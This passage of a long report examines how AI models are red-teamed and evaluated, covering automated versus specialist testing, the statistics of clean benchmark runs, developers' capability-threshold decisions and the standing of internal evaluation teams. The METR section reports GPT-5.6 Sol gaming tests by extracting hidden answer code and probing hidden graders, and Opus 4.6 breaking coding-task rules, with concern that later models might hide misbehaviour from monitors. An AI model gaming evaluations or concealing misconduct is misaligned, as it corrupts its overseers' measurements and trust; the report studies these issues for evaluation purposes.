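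Yet none of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming language models, though they knew such expertise existed and some said it would help. A few had worked with such experts on other projects, such as drug discovery. Some participants preferred work that contributed a new technique, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues suggest that machine-learning research generally rewards technical novelty more than careful study of where harm occurs.

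The type of interaction matters because some harms develop gradually. Nineteen participants tested only a single question and answer. A test like that can't detect a companion chatbot that becomes more manipulative over several weeks, since each message might look harmless on its own.

Participants also rarely asked whom a risk would affect. If a dataset's builder doesn't consider particular groups, such as lonely teenagers or older people, nobody writes prompts with them in mind or looks for graders who understand them. The final score then measures risk to a generic person and doesn't show that some people might be in more danger.

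The study has a narrow sample. Fifteen of the participants were PhD students, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. The researchers also left out work on security exploits and computer code, where specialists might have had a larger role. OpenAI has recruited a network of outside experts for its red teaming, and SecureBio's virologists test models for several companies, so the findings apply better to public, mostly academic datasets than to a large developer's biology tests. The researchers specialise in human-computer interaction and recommend more involvement by their own field. Their view that context is missing depends partly on that perspective, but their finding that outside experts were absent does not.

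Spelda and Stritecky (2025) explain in *Security practices in AI development* that developers typically retrain a model on the prompts that caused it to fail. A harm that no one tested for is therefore left out of the retraining as well.

### The case for automated attackers

Automation lets red teams test and review more material than people could alone. A participant in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study had helped run a competition that produced more than two million conversations, far more than his team could pay people to read. In an early automated exercise in 2022, Google DeepMind used one language model to write prompts for another and a classifier to find offensive replies. Singh and colleagues report that DeepMind tested about ten times as many prompts as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. With so much data, DeepMind's researchers discovered that the tested model had seen one offensive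 joke hundreds of times in training, and they recommended removing the joke from the training data.

Researchers have since gone further, claiming that automated attackers find more weaknesses than people do, faster and at lower cost. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, traces this claim to three papers from 2025: *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* by Rob Mulla and colleagues, *AIRTBench* by Ads Dawson and colleagues, and one by Zhou and colleagues. The benchmarks include Crucible, AIRTBench and HarmBench. Gaikwad accepts the result, without giving figures for the size of the advantage, but disagrees with people who conclude from it that human red teamers are becoming unnecessary.

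A fair comparison between a person and a program requires the same targets and the same definition of success for both. This makes the result easier to trust, but neither gets credit for noticing a problem the organisers forgot, even though finding such problems is one of the main reasons to employ a specialist.

### Gaikwad's coverage argument

Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, builds a general argument from this limitation. Every benchmark rests on a threat model, which is the set of harms, attacks and settings that its authors chose to test. Those choices reflect the authors' circumstances, at present usually the English language, American or British law, and Western institutions. An automated attacker can search that set more thoroughly than a person could, but the search doesn't reveal that the set is incomplete. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the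 difference between the people a threat model covers and the people who actually use the system, and argues that closing it requires evaluators from other settings.

Part of this is true by definition, of human testers as well as programs. The claim that automated systems can't suggest missing harms is empirical, and the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench is some evidence against it. GPT-5.5 found many local differences for that adaptation, although someone had to ask it to look, and it worked from physicians' criteria.

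Gaikwad also relies on precedents from other fields. Academic cryptographers spent years checking the mathematics of their systems, but in 1993 Ross Anderson found that almost all fraud at cash machines came from errors in implementation, deployment and human procedures. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

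These cases show that a sound test can miss a whole group of people or failures, but they are weaker evidence that outsiders must find the omission. Gaikwad credits researchers from outside the cryptographic community with discovering attacks on hardware, yet two of the papers cited for this appeared at CRYPTO and EUROCRYPT, the field's own conferences. Researchers reported the oximeter problem in an anaesthesiology journal in 2005, 15 years before the better-known study. Specialists had therefore already noticed the problem but lacked the power to get the devices changed.

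### Testing the argument

To Gaikwad's credit, the note states three results that would count against it:

- An automated attacker using an English-centred list finds local harms as often as evaluators who know the place.
- The harms that English benchmarks miss turn out to be spread randomly across languages and countries.
- Systems for reporting AI incidents pick up harms in other languages as quickly as harms in English.

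Gaikwad tested only the prediction about languages. The experiment put 100 HarmBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. One program translated the requests and another labelled the replies safe or unsafe. After Gaikwad set aside 25 requests involving copyright, the model gave no unsafe replies to the remaining 75 in English. In the other five languages it gave 35 unsafe replies to 375 requests (9.3%), five to eight per language.

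Gaikwad reports a probability of 0.0013 of seeing such a difference by chance. This calculation assumes that the 375 replies are independent, but they come from the same 75 requests translated five times. Comparing one language at a time with English avoids the problem. Tagalog had the fewest failures, with five requests that failed in Tagalog but not in English and none that did the reverse. If language made no difference, the probability that all five would fail in Tagalog rather than English is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. For Swahili and Bengali, with eight failures each, it is (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. The difference is therefore probably not due to chance, but it could be partly due to the labelling program, which may make more mistakes in some languages. No Yoruba speaker, for instance, checked the Yoruba replies.

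Removing the copyright requests also sharpened the contrast, because the model did reproduce English song lyrics when asked. Gaikwad had a sensible reason for removing them. The model couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so its failure to reproduce them wasn't evidence about its safeguards. Still, one person removed a quarter of the list after deciding that it measured the wrong thing. A participant in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study had likewise dropped 100 HarmBench prompts because he disagreed with what the benchmark counted as a copyright violation.

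The experiment's larger weakness is that it used HarmBench's own harms, so it found familiar harms in new languages rather than a harm that HarmBench had omitted. It was also almost entirely automated. Once Gaikwad had decided to change the language, ordinary tools found the failures in about two hours on one computer. This supports the narrower conclusion that a person has to think of widening the search, but a program can then carry it out.

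The other evidence in the note has similar limits. MM-ART, an automated method, found up to 195% more safety failures in long non-English conversations than in single English questions. That comparison changes both the language and the length of the conversation, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a 71% increase from the same research after only five turns in English. UbuntuGuard is closer to the evidence Gaikwad needs. Its builders used queries from 155 African domain experts and found that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages. But the note doesn't report any comparison with an automated system given the same task.

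Developers might also close the gap by correcting problems after release. Gaikwad replies that databases of AI incidents depend mostly on English-language news, so developers may never learn of harm to people whom those journalists don't cover. This is plausible, and it would apply to some groups in English-speaking countries too. The most important experiment would test the first of Gaikwad's three predictions directly, by asking local specialists and a capable automated system to find harms missing from the same list. Until someone runs it, the evidence supports including evaluators from other settings but doesn't show that automation can't do their job.

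### Specialists, crowds and automation compared

Each way of finding failures has a different weakness, which makes it hard to rank them on a single scale.

| | Specialists probing freely | Crowds and public events | Automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Deep in their own field, weak outside it | Broad and closer to ordinary use, but often shallow | Very many variations on the harms in its instructions |
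| Cost | High for each person | Lower for each person, though judging takes time | Low for each prompt, though good model graders can be expensive |
| Repeatability | Low, since results depend on who takes part | Low, but others can reuse the prompts | High for the procedure, less so for the grades |
| Who interprets the result | The specialist, then the developer | The participants or a panel of judges | A classifier or model, sometimes with human checks |

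An industry researcher told Singh and colleagues that her team used a full red team only for major releases, because using one for every small change would be too expensive and slow. Automated tests can run after each change, so they might catch a fault introduced by a minor update that a developer using only specialists would miss. However, a developer that used only automation might repeat the same incomplete test hundreds of times.

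Automated results are also less repeatable than they look. One participant in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study found that a model grader could give different scores to the same prompt. He used three automatic graders to compensate, which helps if they make different mistakes but not if they share a definition of harm that a specialist would reject. Only eight of the 22 participants included any human checks. Most of them had no set criteria for choosing the checkers, and one described his as well educated and good at English.

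Human interpretation is slow. At DEF CON in 2024, participants had software that automatically ran each prompt many times, but a team of judges still read every report by hand and worked throughout the weekend. CSET concludes that organisations that automate red teaming will probably still need subject-matter experts, because software can't decide which failures to look for and people often disagree about what counts as harm. Model graders have improved since 2024. Better graders would reduce the judges' workload, but people would still have to decide whose definition of harm to apply.

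The methods can be combined. Specialists and people from affected groups could propose new harms, automated attackers could search for examples of each, and specialists could check a sample of the results. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026), in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, suggest that researchers develop ways to calibrate automated methods against human expertise. Gaikwad recommends measuring separately how efficiently a tester searches a given list of harms and how quickly testers add new kinds of harm to it. A tester could raise the count of new harms by splitting one harm into ten, so someone who knows the field would have to decide which additions were worth keeping.

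Specialists would also need a way to get those additions accepted. An expert in auditing algorithms told Singh and colleagues that, after one exercise, the developers said they might use his team's prompts to update their safety filters. Changes to the content policy, the rules about what the model may produce, also seemed possible. He never found out whether the developers had changed the filters or the policy.

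## Where test results run out and judgement decides

After testing a model, a developer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to release. Sometimes the results leave little doubt, as when a model readily gives working instructions for a nerve agent, but often they leave the question open. A harm may be too rare to appear in a test, the model may have passed every test available, the score may depend on how evaluators treat cheating, or success on written questions may not carry over to a laboratory. Someone then has to make a judgement, and it isn't always clear who made it.

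### Harms too rare to appear in a test

Suppose evaluators send a model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. Its true rate of harmful answers may be zero, or it may be too low to show up in 1,000 requests. If each request independently has the same probability p of producing a harmful answer, the probability of no harmful answers in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

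upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.3%. If a service received a million similar requests a year, as many as 3,000 harmful answers would still be consistent with the test result. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean trials.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same mathematics to work out how much a clean run should change anyone's mind. Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result could change the odds that a model's risk is elevated rather than acceptable, given a fixed testing budget. In the main example, the acceptable harm rate is half the elevated one. The odds after a clean run are

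new odds = old odds × (chance of a clean run if risk is elevated ÷ chance if it is acceptable)

The table applies this formula to a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. It assumes that elevated and acceptable risk seemed equally likely before the test.

| Elevated harm rate | Acceptable harm rate | Chance of a clean run if risk is elevated | Probability of elevated risk after a clean run |
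|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 59% | 44% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 95% | 49% |

A clean run, in which no harm appears, is strong evidence against harms that occur once in a hundred requests but almost no evidence against harms that occur once in ten thousand. More prompts help, but evaluators can run only so many. Kaur calculates that a clean run of 100,000 trials can't halve the odds of elevated risk if the harm rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends that evaluators stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Nobody has measured whether help with biological weapons is that rare, and Kaur doesn't claim that it is.

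The calculation depends on several assumptions. One is the choice to compare each harm rate with half that rate, which makes the benchmarks look somewhat weak. Comparing it with a model that never gives a harmful answer would take about half as many prompts, but that makes little difference when a test needs hundreds of times more prompts than it has.

Other assumptions make benchmarks look stronger than they are. Test builders often write many prompts from one template, so the trials aren't independent. If each template has 25 variants whose results are slightly correlated (0.1), the prompts contain about 29% as much information as the same number of independent ones. The test prompts must also resemble real use. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 queries from ordinary users and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This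 is unsurprising for tests of misuse, and it doesn't show how closely the prompts resemble real attacks.

Kaur also audited eight test suites with between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven were long enough that a model with a 1% harm rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no harmful answers. None was long enough to meet that standard for a model with a 0.1% harm rate, which would have a 12% chance of producing no harmful answers even on the longest suite. Detecting that a new model had halved a 1% harm rate would take about 3,700 prompts for each model, more than any of the suites contained.

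The audit compares the suites' length but not their quality. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and only the number of items differed between suites in the calculations. A clean run also means different things on different suites, because one measures unnecessary refusals and another consists of multiple-choice questions.

### What a specialist's failed attack is worth

Skilled red teaming could provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. For example, a team of virologists might have attacks that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine (0.9 ÷ 0.1). Kaur calculates that equally strong evidence about a harm that occurs once in a thousand requests would take about 4,400 fixed prompts.

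These figures are invented to illustrate the formula. To find the real ones, evaluators would need to test the team on a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability, and know how often the team raises a false alarm about an acceptable model. If a team succeeded against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure would be very little evidence that a model was acceptable. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often a red team succeeds against them.

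The number of attempts can also be misleading. A virologist who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last answer, has completed one trial, not a hundred. A second trial would require someone else to start again without knowing what she had tried.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur's formula multiplies the odds of elevated risk before the test by how many times worse an unsafe release is than an unnecessary delay. The result is the factor by which the odds must fall. Suppose executives consider an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay. If specialists think elevated and acceptable risk are equally likely, the odds must fall by a factor of 100, which takes 9,204 clean prompts for a harm rate of 0.1%. If they put the chance of elevated risk at 20%, the odds need to fall only by a factor of 25, which takes about 6,400 prompts.

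Domain specialists are well placed to estimate the starting odds, and evaluation specialists can do the calculation. Neither group has special authority to decide how much harm is worth risking to avoid a delay. At present, a developer's management decides this whenever it approves a release, even if it never states a figure.

### When a model passes the threshold tests

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict a model. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models.

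Developers often test for a threshold indirectly. They choose tasks that any model with the dangerous ability should manage, so a model that fails them probably lacks it. A model that passes may still lack the ability, because the tasks are easier than the dangerous activity itself. Once models pass nearly all of them, the tests are saturated and can no longer rule out the ability.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes such a case. A model would cross one of the company's thresholds if it could do the whole job of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. Anthropic worried that such a model could speed up AI development until the company's methods for managing risk no longer worked. In one test of this ability, the model had to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic had estimated that an expert would need 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 achieved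 427-fold with an experimental set of supporting tools and 190-fold with the standard ones. It still fell short on a few other tasks, but Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. The survey asked whether the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher in their area after three months of improvements to the tools around it. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said it was likely or already possible, partly because several had given answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. All five either had had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported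 the result as 0 of 16.

These employees were specialists in AI research who also used the model, so they knew things about it that the automated tests didn't show. They reported that it lost track of large codebases, struggled to revise its plans and overlooked consequences that the tests didn't cover. But their estimates of how much it increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

The follow-up could also only lower the number of positive answers. Anthropic doesn't report asking the 11 sceptics whether they had understood the question, and some of them might have become less sceptical on reflection. It had set no pass mark for the survey in advance, saying only that a model above the threshold should receive many positive answers across most areas of work, so it is unclear whether five out of 16 would have been enough.

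In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi criticised Anthropic for releasing the model on the basis of a survey of its own employees, but added that other companies' systems were worse. In a second post, thezvi agreed with the decision to release it. The criticism was that such a process couldn't be relied on for later models, even if it had reached the right answer this time.

### Specialists' opinions on biological risk

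Specialists had a larger role in assessing whether Opus 4.6 had crossed Anthropic's next threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model scored too high on several automated biology tests for Anthropic to use them to rule this out. Anthropic gave more weight to experiments with people and to the opinions of more than a dozen experts, including virologists and immunologists, who probed the model. They generally found it useful for speeding up research, but it invented citations, was overconfident and was poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones.

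In one experiment, people with doctoral-level expertise wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial and the scoring rubric, which listed 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic had previously said that if people using the model averaged fewer than 4.5 failures, that would be an important sign of increasing ability. After further analysis and consultation with experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8 because it thought this better reflected the problems people would meet when trying to carry out a protocol.

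The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the change made no difference this time. It could in future, because a model whose users averaged three failures would cross the old threshold but not the new one. The experts may well have been right that even a few critical errors would ruin the work. But a fixed threshold constrains the company less if the company can change it on advice that outsiders can't examine.

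Comparing models was also difficult. Users of the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, but they had four days for the task and the Opus 4.6 group had three, so the difference in failures may not mean that the newer model was less helpful.

Anthropic acknowledged substantial uncertainty about its conclusion, partly because restrictions on information limited its understanding of who might attempt such an attack and what they would need. Government specialists have some of the missing knowledge. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, for example, tests the models for nuclear risks itself and gives Anthropic only general results and guidance.

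Internal teams summarised the evidence, and another team criticised their report. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then made the final decision on which safeguards the model required. They concluded that the model had crossed neither threshold.

### Decisions made under "cannot rule out"

When a developer is unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it can act as if the model has. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help with weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). It took a similar approach with Opus 4.6. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but still promised a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which its policy would have required if the model had crossed the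 threshold.

Anthropic was less cautious about the higher biological threshold. It wrote that ruling the threshold out was less clear than it would like, but it didn't add the next level of protection. A report costs much less than a new level of security, which may partly explain the difference. When a developer can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, someone still has to decide how much doubt justifies the cost of more safeguards.

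Anthropic has since changed its thresholds and how it uses them. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the company's policy now puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall risk. This lets assessors consider evidence that no single test covers, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to show that a company has broken its own rule.

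Applying CB-2, the newer threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, almost requires specialist judgement. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace the experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit from a small number of world-leading specialists. An assessor therefore has to know what those experts contribute, including what they don't write down.

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed CB-2 either, based largely on a comparison with Mythos 5. Opus 5 did about as well on the automated tests and slightly better on some, but Anthropic had other evidence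 that Mythos 5 was stronger in this area.

Comparing a new model with an older one avoids repeating expensive work, and Anthropic may omit uplift trials when a model doesn't advance the state of the art. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reached its overall conclusion by comparing that model with the company's most capable one. However, a conclusion reached this way can't be more reliable than the earlier assessment it depends on. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, it could be wrong about Opus 5 for the same reason, and more benchmarks comparing the two wouldn't reveal the mistake.

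Outside evaluators sometimes have to rely on judgement too. OpenAI's policy includes a threshold, called Critical, for AI that can improve itself. METR (2026), whose staff specialise in evaluation, concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach that threshold. METR's own test had not produced a reliable score, so it relied on OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These suggested that the model was not far ahead of others.

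### How to count cheating

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol had failed because the model cheated. The test estimates a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better result. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used an intermediate submission to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade it. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software.

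METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate for GPT-5.6 is at least 24 times the lowest, even though the estimates use the same answers and differ only in the scoring rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and equates the highest with nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

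Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks from which METR could learn most about the model. Such tasks were already scarce. Even after METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Without some of them, the upper end of the interval rose to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

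METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The best one to use depends partly on what someone wants to know. An employer deciding whether to give the model a week's programming would care about honest solutions. Someone worried about a model evading its restrictions should treat the cheating as a result in its own right. A security engineer could judge how much skill an exploit required, which a pass or fail mark doesn't show.

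Evaluation specialists also decide what counts as cheating and how hard to look for it. Any attempt they miss counts as an honest success under all three rules. METR thinks the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so two careful teams might get different rates. Reading transcripts helps, but it takes time. Anthropic used Claude to look for such problems in its tests of Opus 4.6, and found that the model had repeatedly broken the rules of two coding tasks. Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to fix its testing software under time pressure, and acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could exploit this.

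METR's interpretation of the misbehaviour shows how far a conclusion can depend on judgement. METR found the visible cheating and the incidents OpenAI had reported somewhat reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious misconduct. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to hide it.

This reasoning is plausible, but it makes the number of incidents a poor guide to safety, because either a high or a low number could be reassuring or alarming. Evidence about how well the monitoring works would help to tell which. Evaluators could, for instance, plant known examples of misconduct and measure how many the monitors catch, much as Kaur suggests testing red teams on a model known to be dangerous. METR warns that the usual tests before release can't settle the question, because answering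 it requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

### From written answers to laboratory work

High scores on biology questions also don't show what a person could do with the answers. OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as the average specialist on the Virology Capabilities Test. It was also one of the models available in a laboratory trial of novices by Hong and colleagues. In that trial, 5.2% of people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The models had no safety filters that might have blocked useful answers.

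The trial was too imprecise to show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned it on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group would succeed. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The observed ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The statistically insignificant difference is therefore weak evidence of safety, for much the same reason that a clean run on a short benchmark is.

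The pooled estimate, a 1.4-fold increase in success at a typical task, was more favourable to the models. Its interval includes the possibility of no benefit, although the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

The result for cell culture also depended on whom the researchers counted. Among everyone assigned to a group, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The second comparison may better represent a determined person, but unlike the first, it doesn't preserve the random assignment, and people who kept attending could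 differ in other ways from those who stopped.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. One is that specialists write benchmark questions in technical language and can spot a bad answer, while a novice may not know what to ask or when to doubt the reply. The other is that the participants may have used the models badly. Forty per cent of those with language models never uploaded an image, even though much of the work involved judging things by eye. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so extra use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

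Experts disagree on how to interpret such evidence. Anthropic reports that the specialists it surveyed generally considered hands-on skill important, but some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated. The company uses a probabilistic model to estimate how much its test results mean in the real world, but says it is still unsure how well they translate. People must still supply the assumptions that such a model makes explicit.

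The trial's models are also out of date. The newest is Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do, because people can add better tools and are learning to use the models more skilfully. A developer assessing a model in late 2026 therefore has recent benchmark scores that don't measure laboratory work, and a laboratory trial of models that are more than a year old. Virologists can judge which obstacles remain, and evaluation specialists can explain how much each study can detect. Management decides whether to keep, strengthen or relax the safeguards while the answer is uncertain.

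### Making judgement checkable

When a decision depends on opinion, a developer can make that opinion easier to examine. One method is structured elicitation, in which an organiser asks several specialists the same precise questions and records their answers before they discuss them. The specialists then exchange reasons and may revise their answers, and the organiser reports the range of views before and after the discussion.

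Anthropic's staff survey had some of these features. The company asked about a defined job and a three-month period, and published the original answers as well as the final count. To make the survey stricter, it could have explained the threshold to everyone and set a pass mark beforehand, then asked the sceptics the same follow-up questions. It could also have included outside specialists, although they would have known less about the job.

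An outside evaluator can check more than Anthropic publishes. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR received the list of survey questions, details of the follow-up and an internal review of the company risk report it was assessing. With this material, a reviewer can notice a leading question or an uneven follow-up, though the employees' opinions may still be wrong. The same arrangement could work for biological evidence that is too dangerous to publish, provided the reviewer had the necessary security clearance.

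Some forecasts can also be checked against later results. The panel that predicted the results of the novice trial expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the models did not. Anyone who now asks the same specialists about the next model can take that error into account. Anthropic could likewise have gone back to its 16 employees after three months. Five months after the survey, it reported that the more capable Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. This only partly supports the 11 sceptics, because the comparison wasn't limited to entry-level staff and Anthropic was again judging its own model.

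An organiser can score specialists' forecasts on narrow questions, such as whether a novice will complete a particular step or how many critical errors a protocol will contain, but nobody can score their estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. Good forecasts on the narrow questions would be some reason to trust the same specialists' estimates of catastrophe, though the skill may not carry over. Kaur leaves it to future work to calculate how much evidence structured elicitation or an uplift trial can provide.

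Kaur also proposes a standard form for reporting clean test results. Evaluators would state what counted as one trial, how closely the trials were related, how often the method succeeds against a model known to be dangerous, and how bad they assumed an error would be. If a harm was probably too rare to test for, they would have to say so and name the other evidence they were using. A virologist could then challenge the assumption about viruses without disputing the statistics.

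Recording dissent would serve a similar purpose. If two of a dozen specialists thought a model had crossed a threshold, a report of the group's general view could hide the disagreement. Publishing the number of dissenters and their reasons, where this is safe, would let others test those reasons when new evidence arrives. But a record doesn't oblige anyone to act on it, as the minuted warnings about the Røros line showed. A developer could require whoever approves a release to reply in writing to each recorded objection.

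## What gives an internal evaluation team influence, or takes it away

An internal evaluation team can find a dangerous fault in its company's model and still fail to get it fixed. Whether it succeeds depends partly on its standing, which is its power to be heard and to affect decisions. Some of that standing comes from reputation, which is hard to judge from outside. The rest comes from arrangements that a reader could check at any company.

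| Factor | What to check |
|---|---|
| Reporting line | Whether the team answers to the person who has to launch the product on time |
| Point of entry | How much of the product can still change when testing starts |
| Power to delay release | Who can stop a release, and who can overrule them |
| Staff and computing | How many testers there are, how senior they are, and how much computing power they control |
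| Protection for dissent | What happens to people who object, and whether anyone has to answer them |

A team can have one of these without the others. The Norwegian railway's head of traffic safety, for example, could warn the chief executive in person but couldn't make anyone install the missing safeguard.

### Interviews with red teamers in China

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) examines what helps or hinders AI red teams. The researchers interviewed 17 people in China who red team generative AI or do closely related work. Some worked for technology companies or firms that sell red teaming, some for universities, and a few on government projects. The researchers asked about daily tasks, tools, relations with other departments and the strain of looking at harmful material, then sorted the answers into themes.

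The study recruited participants through social networks and referrals, so the sample isn't representative. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year, and only two were women. The paper lists 17 participants but often gives totals out of 15, perhaps because the first two interviews were used to develop the questions. Most participants were testers or researchers, so the managers they criticised had little chance to give their side. The study is good evidence of the problems a red team can face, but not of how common they are.

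### When testing begins

Eleven participants described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described it beginning just before release. By then, fixing a serious fault can be expensive and can delay the launch. One participant, who worked for an outside firm, recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that they should let the blue team (the people defending the system) win, to avoid a lot of trouble later.

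Another outside tester worked on weather-forecasting software. His team first made the system produce false reports of disasters. The leaders tolerated this finding, which required nothing of them, and thought the reports might be useful for promoting the product on social media. Then the team broke into the underlying system and paused the sensors that supplied its data. The defenders couldn't fix this weakness because it was in the system's basic design. The leaders were furious at a finding that called for a redesign, and they ordered the team to stop.

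Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, so that testers can raise a problem before the company has spent heavily on a flawed design. The advice is reasonable but untested, since the study didn't compare teams that started early with those that started late. Working closely with developers also has a drawback. One participant said red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults in predictable places. A company could reduce this problem by bringing in some new testers before release.

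A company can also make a late objection more expensive, as Boeing did with its 787 airliner. Boeing had been putting copper foil on part of the wings to carry away current from a lightning strike, which might otherwise ignite the fuel. In late 2018 it decided the foil was unnecessary, and it made about 40 sets of wings without it before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approved the change. FAA specialists rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later.

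This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. One FAA official told the staff that Boeing was gaming the system, because it could now argue that scrapping the wings would cost millions. A senior FAA manager saw nothing wrong, because in his view manufacturers may build whatever they like at their own financial risk, as long as they don't deliver it without approval.

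### Who hears about a problem

The committee mainly investigated the two 737 MAX crashes. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving false readings. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives did much of the certification work for the FAA.

Under an older system, these representatives dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 of them, and its managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's technical staff. This saved the FAA time but also reduced the information it received. Several representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. None of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

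Information also failed to spread within the FAA. Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016 to give it more control over the aircraft. The FAA's test pilots learned of the change, but the staff responsible for pilot training and for overseeing Boeing did not hear about it until after the first crash.

Most of the FAA's specialists never knew enough about MCAS to object to it, so this was not a case of managers overruling them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure believes the specialists would probably have seen the danger if they had known the details. Nobody can confirm this, but it is a good reason to check what a team is told as well as whom it reports to. An AI evaluation team that reports directly to the chief executive could still miss important problems if it learns about a model only from the product's managers.

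### Who can stop a launch

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles before, and managers had come to treat it as a routine problem. During the flight, engineers asked for pictures of the damaged area, but mission managers didn't obtain them.

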